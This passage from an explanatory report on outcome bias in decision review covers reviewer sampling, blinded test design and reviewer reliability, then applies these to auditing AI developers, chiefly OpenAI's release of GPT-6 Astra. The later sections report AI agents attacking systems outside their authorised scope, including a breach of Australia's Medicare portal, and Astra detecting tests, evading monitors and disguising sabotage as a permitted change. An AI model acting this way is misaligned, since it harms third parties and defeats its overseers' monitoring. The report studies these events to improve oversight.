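Besides its failures, an organisation can review a random sample of all its decisions, successes that resemble the failures, or near misses, in which a failure almost happened. The table shows each remedy applied to the same 1,000 decisions, on the assumptions that near misses are three times as common as failures among both careless and careful decisions, and that the successes matched to failures are as likely to have been careless as successes in general.

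| Files reviewed | Careless decisions found | What the review can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 failures | 20 of 36 | What went wrong in each case | No successes for comparison |
| 108 decisions at random | About 22 of 108 | How common carelessness is | Only about 4 failures |
| 36 failures and 72 matched successes | 20 of 36 failures, about 13 of 72 successes | What distinguishes failures from successes | Cannot test anything used for matching |
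| 108 near misses | 60 of 108 | Where a failure could happen next | Someone has to notice and report them |

Random sampling is the only one of these that directly measures how good an organisation's decisions are. It needs a list of all decisions to draw from, which is another reason to keep pre-decision records. Many of the decisions will be trivial, so it makes sense to sample a larger share of the high-stakes ones, provided the final calculation weights each group properly.

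Matched successes are better for finding causes. For each failure, the case manager picks two successful decisions of the same kind from the same period, as the researchers did for the Norwegian breech births. If the failures more often lacked a test in intensive care, for example, that is a reason to require one. But matching too closely can hide a cause, because a hospital that compares only decisions by the same manager can't learn whether the manager is the problem.

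If the case manager draws the 72 successes at random instead of matching them, the same reviews can also be used to estimate the overall rate of careless decisions. Finding 13 careless decisions among the 72 successes suggests about 174 among all 964. Adding the 20 from the failures gives 194 in 1,000, close to the true 200. For most organisations, this is probably the best use of 108 reviews, because every failure is examined without treating the failures as typical of all decisions.

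### Near misses that look like successes

Near misses give a panel more cases to learn from without anyone having to be hurt first, but people often fail to recognise them. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. This is outcome bias in the manager's favour, since only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

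In a second set of studies, near misses led people to take more risk. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed all participants the same data on past failures and gave some of them an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who received it chose a riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They also considered whether the participants might have been reasoning correctly, since a hazard that repeatedly does no damage may be smaller than it looked.

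The way someone describes a near miss also affects how people respond to it. In a later experiment on hurricanes, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who heard of a past near miss with no bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard of no near miss. Including vivid negative information prevented this drop. A report on a near miss should therefore describe the harm that nearly occurred as well as say that everyone was safe.

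*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts the term "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, and excludes last-minute heroic rescues. This distinction is useful in the hospital case, where pharmacists caught all four wrong doses in the software trial. If a routine check of every order caught them, a safeguard worked. But if a pharmacist caught one by happening to glance at the right screen, the hospital was lucky, and a reviewer should treat that dose almost as seriously as an overdose.

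It helps to define a near miss by the danger rather than the outcome. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, nuclear engineers use the term when a fault raises the risk of damage to a reactor's core enough that the US regulator sends an inspection team. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) similarly recommends prioritizing near misses by how severe the outcome could have been. Leaders may also affect whether people recognize near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study in which recognition of near misses at NASA rose when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

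### Giving one file two endings

An organisation that chooses better cases will still not know how much outcomes influence its reviewers. It can measure this by giving each reviewer the same file with a randomly chosen ending.

The endings can be very short. In the *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replication, the heart patient's story ended with either "The operation succeeded" or "The operation failed". For a test based on the hospital case, the case manager would disguise the names and end half the copies with "No patient came to harm in the first three months" and half with "In April, a patient received ten times the intended dose". Everything else should be identical, including the file's title and the folder's label.

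A computer should decide which reviewer gets which ending, because a case manager might give the harder version to the more experienced reviewers. Each reviewer grades the decision alone, and the case manager locks the grade before reviewers can discuss the case. Reviewers then say how the case ended, so the case manager can check that they noticed the ending. Afterwards, the case manager should explain the test and keep the invented ending out of personnel records.

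The test must measure how much reviewers' judgments change with the outcome, because a reviewer can be lenient overall and still be influenced by it. In a study by Lea and colleagues, patient safety experts held staff less responsible overall than the public did, but the share recommending punitive action rose by almost the same amount in both groups. It rose from 15% after little or no harm to 24% after a death among experts, and from 25% to 34% among the public. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias, but only 41 experts took part, too few to establish whether it does.

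### How many reviewers the test needs

Researchers usually want a test with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two equal groups, the number of reviewers needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

where d is the same measure of effect size as in the meta-analyses of hindsight bias. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. If an organisation's outcome effect is about as large as Guilbault and colleagues' average of .39, it needs 104 reviewers per group.

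Testing a defence takes far more people, because it means comparing two gaps, one with the defence and one without. Suppose the defence halves the effect, from .39 to .195. The result now contains random error from four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed per group. The difference to be detected is also half as large, which quadruples that number.

| Question | Difference to detect | Reviewers per group | Total |
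|---|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome influence our reviewers? | .39 | 104 | 208 |
| Does a defence remove the whole effect? | .39 | 207 | 828 |
| Does a defence halve the effect? | .195 | 826 | 3,304 |

A test needs fewer people when the effect is large. About 20 doctors per group would usually be enough to detect a gap like the one in the Dutch abdominal-pain case, where a bad outcome halved the share who rated the care adequate. But nobody can assume a gap that large before running the test, and the headache case in the same experiment showed no significant gap.

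Most experiments on defences are much smaller than the table requires, so many of their conclusions are unreliable. If a defence really halves an average-sized outcome effect, a study with four groups of 25 has only about an 8% chance of a significant result, so the defence will nearly always appear to have failed. Any significant benefit will be greatly exaggerated, because only a reduction of at least .78 is significant, which is four times the true reduction and twice the entire outcome effect.

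Small studies can also make a useless defence look successful. Researchers sometimes find a significant outcome effect without the defence and no significant effect with it, and conclude that the defence works. With 50 people per group, a real effect of .39 reaches significance only about half the time. A defence that does nothing will therefore produce this pattern in about a quarter of studies (0.5 × 0.5). The correct test is whether the two effects differ significantly.

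The best-known results come from Anderson and colleagues' experiment with 157 judges. The judges were split among at least four conditions, so each condition had at most about 39 if the groups were equal. Listing people who might have been harmed helped, but that finding should be repeated with more judges before anyone relies on it. Listing alternative outcomes showed no benefit, but this is even less conclusive because a study of that size could easily miss a moderate one.

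### Having each reviewer rate many files

Few organisations have 208 reviewers, but most can ask a few dozen people to read several files each. Half the reviewers would get the first file with a good outcome and the second with a bad one, and the rest would get the reverse. If ten ratings from one person were as informative as single ratings from ten people, 21 reviewers with ten files each would be enough to detect an average effect.

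Fewer ratings may be needed if each person rates both endings, because a reviewer's strictness affects both and cancels out in the comparison. In Lea and colleagues' experiment, stable differences between participants accounted for 27% to 51% of the variation in answers, depending on the question. If the same were true here, about 100 to 150 ratings would be enough instead of 208. The analysis has to account for the tendency of one person's ratings to resemble one another, as Lea and colleagues' analysis did.

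However, this design assumes that reading one file does not change how people rate the next. Reviewers who see both good and bad endings may guess the purpose and try to be consistent. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* notes that outcome bias is smaller when the same people see both. If the bias fell from .39 to .30, the test would need about 350 ratings instead of 208, before allowing for any gain from cancelling out differences in reviewers' strictness.

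The paper describes an alternative in which people rate ten decisions and then, a week later, rate the same ten with different outcomes. This compares each decision with itself, but the delay is inconvenient, and a professional reviewer would probably remember a detailed case. The experiment instead used different decisions for good and bad outcomes. It paired the good outcomes with rather bad decisions, so that they would not simply belong to the better ones. Giving the same decision a good outcome for some reviewers and a bad outcome for others avoids that problem.

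The design also assumes that the outcome effect is similar from one file to the next. In Plaum and colleagues' experiment, the effect clearly varied between files, so ten unusual files could give a misleading answer. A better design uses 30 files and gives each reviewer a random ten.

A hospital with 30 reviewers could add one test file to each person's work every month and get 360 ratings a year. That is enough to estimate how much knowing the outcome changes its reviewers' ratings. Testing whether a defence halves that effect would take about nine years, so hospitals would have to pool their results. In the meantime, a hospital can adopt a defence that takes little effort because larger studies support it, but it shouldn't claim to have shown that the defence works on its own staff.

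### Why blinded reviewers still disagree

Even reviewers who don't know the outcome often give the same file different grades. Researchers measure this with the intra-class correlation, the share (from 0 to 1) of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between files. The rest comes from some reviewers being stricter than others and from noise, such as a reviewer overlooking a page.

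In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) had 12 physicians carry out 496 reviews of 70 patients' records. The reliability of a single review was only .16 to .26 for chronic lung disease and a collection of acute conditions. Reliability was .46 for diabetes and high blood pressure, which have better evidence on what good treatment is.

A table in *Profiling quality of care* shows where the difference came from. The total variance in ratings was 1.62 for both high blood pressure and acute conditions. Differences between patients' care accounted for 0.75 of this for high blood pressure, which gives a reliability of 0.75 / 1.62 = .46. For acute conditions they accounted for only 0.26, which gives .16. Reliability therefore depends on the files as well as the reviewers. If every file describes similar care, reliability will be low however carefully the reviewers read.

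Reviews of deaths are about as unreliable. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, measured how well doctors agreed on whether deaths had been preventable, and found a reliability of .27 in British hospitals and .23 in American ones. All these patients had died, so differences in outcome can't explain the disagreement, and hiding the outcome would not have removed it. At the British figure, two doctors reading the same two files would agree on which death was more preventable about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

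It is still unclear why reviewers disagree. Te tested whether selected attitudes explained why reviewers judged care differently and found no significant influence. Better questions may improve agreement, although *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation* notes that studies have seldom found the good agreement that structured forms are meant to ensure.

The average of several independent reviews is more reliable than a single review because individual errors partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). The table uses this formula.

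| Reliability of one review | Average of three | Average of five | Reviews needed to reach .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .16 (acute conditions) | .36 | .49 | 21 |
| .25 (roughly, hospital deaths) | .50 | .63 | 12 |
| .46 (diabetes, high blood pressure) | .72 | .81 | 5 |

Twelve reviews per file is too many for routine work, but one or two are a poor basis for ending someone's career. In the British data, 9% of individual reviews called a death probably or definitely preventable. After Manaseki-Holland and colleagues adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, the share of deaths in those categories was below 1%. If a hospital acted every time one reviewer gave such a rating, it would mostly be acting on one doctor's unusual opinion.

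Fewer reviews per file are enough when the aim is to compare departments or years, because reviewers' errors also average out across files. The hospital should then assign files to reviewers at random and, as Manaseki-Holland and colleagues advise, not rely only on its own staff. It can measure how much reviewers disagree by having two people review some of the files. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care* describes a plan for 80 reviewers to read 4,000 records, 800 of them twice, which adds only a fifth to the work.

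Like group discussion, averaging reviewers' grades doesn't remove an error that all the reviewers share, and it makes the biased grade look more trustworthy. Reviewers who know how each case ended may even agree more, because they will all mark down the same files. Agreement may therefore fall slightly after a hospital starts hiding outcomes, but that isn't a reason to reveal outcomes again.

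## Auditing an AI developer's documented decisions

The companies that build the most capable AI models make a few major decisions each year, such as whether to train a model further or release it. The whole industry soon hears how each one turned out, which makes outcome-blinded review difficult. But these companies write a great deal down beforehand and publish some of it, so an auditor does not have to rely on people's memories.

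### What developers write down

OpenAI handles its most dangerous models under its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds. Models that reach the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and they need adequate safeguards before release. Models that reach the Critical threshold could open new routes to severe harm, and they need adequate safeguards during development too.

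OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An auditor should ask for the documents recording the recommendation and the decision, because a difference between them shows that somebody disagreed before the outcome was known. When OpenAI releases a model, it publishes a system card, a long account of the model's test results and safeguards.

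According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers write another document, a safety case, at an earlier stage, before they start reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting, an idea that comes from safety-critical industries. Several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run.

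When OpenAI announced the proposal, it had already begun to put it into practice. In November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

A safety case is less useful to a later reviewer than a good pre-decision record, because its author is arguing for going ahead and doesn't need to list safer options or colleagues' objections. A manager's doubts might also go unrecorded if they let the run proceed, whereas a veto would leave a trace. Each manager should therefore write a short opinion before hearing the others, whatever they decide.

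Under the same proposal, managers' performance reviews would cover their safety cases and their response to any incident. This could introduce outcome bias. If nobody grades a safety case until something has gone wrong, the manager who wrote it will probably get a lower grade than one who wrote an equally good case for a run that went well. Someone should grade each safety case before the run begins and lock the grade.

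Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy, at version 3.4 since 8 July, covers what these reports contain, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. Anthropic also keeps a dated log of changes. In April, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

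The log is useful because the rules have changed quickly. Anthropic's version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, less than five months before version 3.4. A reviewer should judge a decision made in March by version 3.0 and not fault the company for not following a procedure it created at the end of April. Whether the people who wrote version 3.0 made it good enough is a separate question.

Anthropic introduced version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy partly to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary on another site, the new policy replaces some hard commitments with publicly graded goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, defends the change, arguing that admitting constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. That may be true, but a goal is a weaker standard for a reviewer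 because a company can miss it without breaking a rule. One goal in the summary is to keep comprehensive records of critical development activities. Those records would help an auditor more than any published report, but the goal does not show that they exist yet.

The public documents on one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, show how much an outsider can learn.

| | OpenAI's posts before release | System card | What an auditor should request |
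|---|---|---|---|
| Date | One conclusion dated to the night; no date for the decision to release | 3 September 2026 | The time of each approval |
| Options rejected | None listed | A reason for releasing despite weaker monitoring | Later dates or narrower access that managers considered |
| Dissent | None mentioned | Cautions from two outside testers | The advisory group's recommendation and any objections |
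| Probabilities | Test results only | Test results, such as 60 of 499 runs | Forecasts of named outcomes after release |
| Version history | None | Dated change log | The card as it stood on 3 September |

A model that misbehaves in 12% of difficult simulated tasks may do so far less often, or in different ways, when millions of people use it for ordinary work, so the test results are not forecasts. OpenAI's managers must have had some view of the risk after release, but a reviewer cannot learn it from the test results.

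### What the law requires

Some of these records are compulsory. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and describe any involvement of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an auditor may later be able to find out what a company removed. The act does not require an independent audit.

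The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a pre-decision record. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they are meeting binding duties under the EU's AI Act. For models that pose the most serious risks, signatories send regulators a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable, what would undermine that reasoning and how they decided to proceed. They also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may do this in words. They keep their documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, but none of these steps requires them to record who disagreed.

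New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover Astra's release.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI applies the framework to models it has released, but only in some cases to models it uses internally. A decision to let employees use a new model may therefore leave less public documentation than a decision to release one, even though some of the worst incidents of 2026 began in companies' own tests.

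Developers were still proposing further rules in December 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. The leaders did not settle who would enforce this. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

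A limit agreed in advance could give reviewers a fixed standard. But OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist accepts that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare. As InfoCom notes, OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Reviewers would therefore have to rely on the company to tell them whether a model had passed the limit.

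### Building the file on Astra's release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, so the knowledge date is 6 August. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited two reasons for stronger safeguards: the evidence on Astra and a separate July incident in which the company's agents had attacked another firm.

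On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company named Astra its first Critical model. It began the release two days later.

OpenAI made at least four decisions in this sequence. In early August it chose to continue developing Astra under tighter controls, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. By 1 September it had judged the safeguards good enough for release, and on 3 September it released the model.

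An auditor could easily overlook the judgment about the safeguards because nothing visible happened that day. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that the company would not give a release date. But if managers had in effect already made up their minds, evidence that arrived on 2 September could not have influenced them unless somebody reopened the question. An auditor therefore needs to know when each test result arrived, not just whether it came before the release.

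The most contentious evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Before Astra's public release, AISI gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks to see whether it would attack software outside the task, with the filters that normally block such attacks turned off. AISI published its findings on 28 September. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and none for the older GPT-5.5.

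OpenAI seems to have known before it released Astra that the model sometimes behaved this way, though someone who read about the problem in October might think otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, describes the same kind of test. Astra took harmful actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

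The 12% figure belongs in the decision-time file, but the 29.2% figure may not. The 12% figure comes from a sample of 499 runs, which puts the true rate between about 9% and 15%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap unless the 29.2% figure comes from only a few runs. AISI may have changed the simulation or counted the results differently. An auditor should ask when AISI obtained the 29.2% figure and when OpenAI received it.

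The comparison with Sol matters even more. OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol (it behaves more as its developers intend) and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI found that Astra went out of scope more often than Sol on these tasks. The card's account of the test gives no rate for Sol. If OpenAI had AISI's comparison by 3 September, it had evidence against its own claim, at least for this kind of task. If AISI tested Sol only later, the comparison should stay out of the file.

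Even the 12% figure needs another check, because OpenAI revised the card on 9, 22 and 29 September. The change log does not mention adding AISI's results, which suggests that they were there from the beginning, but a copy saved on 3 September would show whether they were. The log also records that on 9 September OpenAI expanded the section on its alignment tests to stress that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable everywhere. A reviewer who read only the later version might credit the company with stressing this at release.

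The table sorts the main evidence by the stage it had reached on 3 September. The last row is a result that Mathur reported in December in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Item | Stage reached by 3 September | Question it permits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test modelled on the July incident: Sol tried to attack off-limits targets in 56% of runs, and Astra in none | Noticed | How much can a test based on one known incident show about other situations? |
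| AISI's report on an August incident in its own tests, involving Sol and an Anthropic model | Obtainable at least | Did OpenAI check Astra for similar behaviour? |
| AISI's test of Astra: 60 of 499 runs, and 2 of 500 with clearer instructions | Noticed, if the original card included it | Why did managers consider this acceptable? |
| Three days of tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator | Noticed | Why did Apollo not get longer? |
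| AISI's further work on whether Astra attacked only because it recognised a simulation | Known to be missing | Should OpenAI have waited? |
| AISI's figures of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol | Not established | When did OpenAI receive them? |
| OpenAI's decision in late September not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not yet exist | None |
| Astra completes AISI's hardest simulated network attack in all 11 full runs | Did not yet exist | None |

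### Whether the release was reasonable

A reviewer can make a serious case against the release without using the last two rows. Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and AISI could not yet tell whether it would act the same way outside a simulation. Apollo found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it used. According to OpenAI's card, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, given this awareness and the short testing period.

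OpenAI's monitoring had also become less reliable. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors when told to. The company therefore relied more on Astra's good behaviour just as tests of that behaviour were becoming harder to interpret.

The decision also has a reasonable defence. The tests with the worst results ran without the safeguards that ordinary users would face, and clearer instructions removed nearly all of the bad behaviour. OpenAI had also run each model on 54,218 tasks replayed from its employees' work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Because Sol was already in use, Astra's risk relative to Sol was relevant as well as its absolute risk. The company also limited access to the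 most advanced cyber abilities.

The reviewer should also ask whom a delay could have harmed. OpenAI argued that such models should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers use them, and a delay would have postponed that help. But the company could have given Astra to defenders first and to everyone else later. Managers may have considered this and rejected it for good reasons, but only an internal list of rejected options would show whether they did.

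The case depends largely on the row about missing evidence. Going ahead is hard to justify if AISI needed another week to find out whether Astra had acted as it did because it recognised the simulation, but easier to defend if the work would have taken six months and might have settled nothing. A reviewer needs AISI's estimate, made before 3 September, of how long the work would take, because everyone now knows how long it took.

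### One breach, several knowledge dates

Shortly before AISI published its findings, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed public and non-public files, Help Net Security reported. Reportedly, the breach happened on 18 June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. An auditor would have to confirm these dates from logs and letters, because each decision in the case has to be reviewed as of a different date.

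| Decision | Time of the decision | Does the breach belong in the file? |
|---|---|---|
| To run the agent with the access it had | On or before 18 June | No, only earlier warnings |
| How to contain the problem | From the discovery in August | Yes |
| When to tell the Australian government | From the discovery to 10 September | Yes, with what OpenAI had established by each day |
| To release Astra | 3 September | Yes, if the people approving the release knew or could have found out |
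| Australian officials' choices about the portal's security | Before 10 September | Only if their own logs could have revealed it |

A review that keeps a single file for "the Medicare breach" could be too harsh or too lenient. It might blame the people who ran the agent in June for a danger that became clear only in August. Or it might excuse a slow report to the government because nobody had foreseen the breach, even though a company doesn't need foresight to promptly report something it already knows.

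"August" is also too vague. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, depending on which day in August it learned of the breach. The exact date can matter legally too, because SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California, although this breach might not count as one.

People in a company learn the same fact at different times. An engineer may see a strange log entry weeks before anyone works out that it came from a break-in, and a lawyer may hear about the break-in before the managers responsible for releases do. The case manager should record a separate knowledge date for each person whose decision is under review. If the security team knew of the breach on 3 September and the managers who approved Astra did not, the reviewer should ask why the news did not reach people who were about to release a more capable model.

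### Finding decisions that reviewers have not heard of

Hardly anyone qualified to review Astra's release could do so without knowing what followed. Changing the names would not help, because reviewers would recognize Astra as OpenAI's first Critical model, and removing that fact would leave out the main reason the decision was difficult. The closest substitute for a foresight group may be the assessments of the system card that outsiders published between 3 and 27 September, before AISI's findings appeared. These outsiders chose to comment, so they are not a random sample, but they could not have known the findings unless AISI or OpenAI had shared them privately.

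Less famous decisions are better suited to blinding. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how the company paused employees' access to a model trained for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI added new tests and monitoring, then restored limited access. If the names were changed, many reviewers would not recognise the case, although anyone who had read the company's account would know how it ended.

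The best decisions to audit are routine approvals that no company announces. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped many internal workloads and assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Each approval was a separate decision with its own date and evidence, and most probably had no notable consequences. A case manager could draw a random sample, add any approvals that ended badly, and remove everything dated after the approval from each file.

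Reviewers can check OpenAI's response to alerts against a fixed standard. Automated monitors look for signs of unauthorised behaviour, and staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Checking this takes little judgment, and a reviewer can compare two times in a log without knowing whether the alert turned out to be real. Deciding whether staff had good reason to call an alert false takes more judgment, so reviewers who don't know what the agent did next should do that part.

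The August incident at AISI shows why a review's sample should include uneventful cases. AISI reported that it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions. If every run had the same internet access, the other 112 were near misses, at least for the test's security. A reviewer who knew how many runs each model had done would learn more from comparing the models across all 122 runs than from studying the 10 alone.

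### Reviewers and confidential records

Few people understand both how AI models work and how a developer makes decisions, and most of them work for a developer, used to, or would like to. Someone from a rival company may want a harsh verdict. Party-blinding, which hides the company's identity from the reviewer, helps little when there are only a handful of companies and a reviewer can recognise each by its methods. AISI has the expertise, but its warning is part of the Astra file, so it would be judging how OpenAI had treated AISI's own work.

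An auditor could ask AI specialists only narrow factual questions, such as whether a test with 500 runs could have detected a given problem. People who review safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would then grade the reasoning. These reviewers know less about AI, but they have no shares in the company and are less likely to have followed the news about it.

Confidentiality is harder to deal with because internal records may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use or methods that a competitor would pay for. Anthropic's policy makes a sensible start by treating what the company publishes separately from what external reviewers may see. But someone who redacts a file after an incident knows the outcome and may remove whatever now looks embarrassing. The company should redact the file when it makes the decision, or show reviewers the full text in a secure room. If something must stay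 hidden, the case manager can still state its date, the kind of information it contains and whether the decision-maker had seen it.

### Evaluators who commit themselves before release

If an organisation cannot hide the outcome from reviewers, it can collect independent judgments before the outcome occurs. One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside a developer, where they can see the evidence as it arrives. Each evaluator would read the same file as the managers and record whether the release was justified, how likely several named problems were, and what evidence was missing. The evaluator would then lock the entry, like any other pre-decision record.

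For Astra, such an evaluator might have written on 2 September that there was a 20% chance that, within a month, an outside tester would report a much higher rate of out-of-scope attacks. Reviewers could not have learned much from a single such forecast. But if five evaluators had independently advised against release, that would have been strong evidence that the danger was visible at the time, and if all five had independently approved it, that would have been strong evidence that the decision was at least defensible.

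Current practice provides part of this. OpenAI gave AISI and Apollo access to Astra before release and published their main findings. Both organisations reported how the model had behaved and how far their results could be trusted. Neither published account includes a dated verdict on whether OpenAI should release the model. Testers may prefer to stay out of that decision, and a company may not want to publish their advice. A sealed verdict would help a later review even if the public never saw it.

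However, keeping the verdict completely sealed would be irresponsible if the evaluator thought the model was dangerous. The evaluator should lock the entry, then give it to the managers at once. Their reply would show whether they had understood it. If the managers changed their plans, the evaluator would add a second entry on the new plan and leave the first unchanged.

Evaluators who depend on a company for office space, access and perhaps a later job may become reluctant to object. Someone outside the company should choose and pay them, and they should serve for a fixed term. They should not sit on the panel that later reviews the same release, because an evaluator who approved it would have a reputation to defend.

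### Language models as reviewers

A language model could grade a decision blind to its outcome, which experts in a small industry cannot do. A model whose training data ended in August 2026 would have no information about what happened to Astra that September. A case manager could disconnect it from the internet, give it the decision-time file and have it grade the decision. The organisation could also store a copy of the model so that anyone could repeat the review years later.

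This idea still needs testing. The case manager would have to be sure when the model's training data ended, because developers often update a model after its main training. A newer model trained on accounts of the outcome would need an instruction to ignore it, and such instructions failed with Fischhoff's students. An older, less capable model whose training data predates the outcome may be a better choice, if it can analyze the file.

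OpenAI's tests of models that monitor other models give some reasons for caution about using a model as a reviewer. One monitor missed two violations because it got confused in long transcripts about the order of events, such as whether approval had come before the code ran, or about which actions needed approval. A reviewer that makes this mistake can't use a decision-time file properly. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to carry out secret sabotage, and Astra presented a forbidden change as a permitted test. A monitor that saw everything except the original instruction did not find the change suspicious enough to flag. A model reviewer might accept a well-written but misleading safety case just as easily.

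A company's own model is also a poor choice for reviewing that company's decisions. Its training may have made it favour its developer, perhaps unintentionally, and the developer could try several versions and report only the most favourable grades. An outsider should choose the model and name it publicly before anyone sees the grades.

An auditor could easily measure how much outcomes influence a model reviewer by giving it two versions of a file, identical except for the outcome, hundreds of times. The model remembers nothing between readings, so it can't try to be consistent with its earlier judgments. A test that would take a hospital's reviewers a year might take an afternoon with a model.

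A large number of grades can give false confidence, because 300 grades from one model are more like a precise measurement of one reviewer's opinion than the opinions of 300 reviewers. The experimenter needs many different files and several models from different developers. AISI has published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable language models are as graders, but consistent grades can still contain outcome bias.

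Models may also recognise the experiment. Astra often suspected that Apollo was testing it, and a model that spots an artificial outcome might ignore it only during the test. The test files should look exactly like real audit files, and the experimenter should check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. Until such tests have shown how a particular model behaves, its grade should count as one opinion among those of the human reviewers, who should record their own opinions before seeing the model's.
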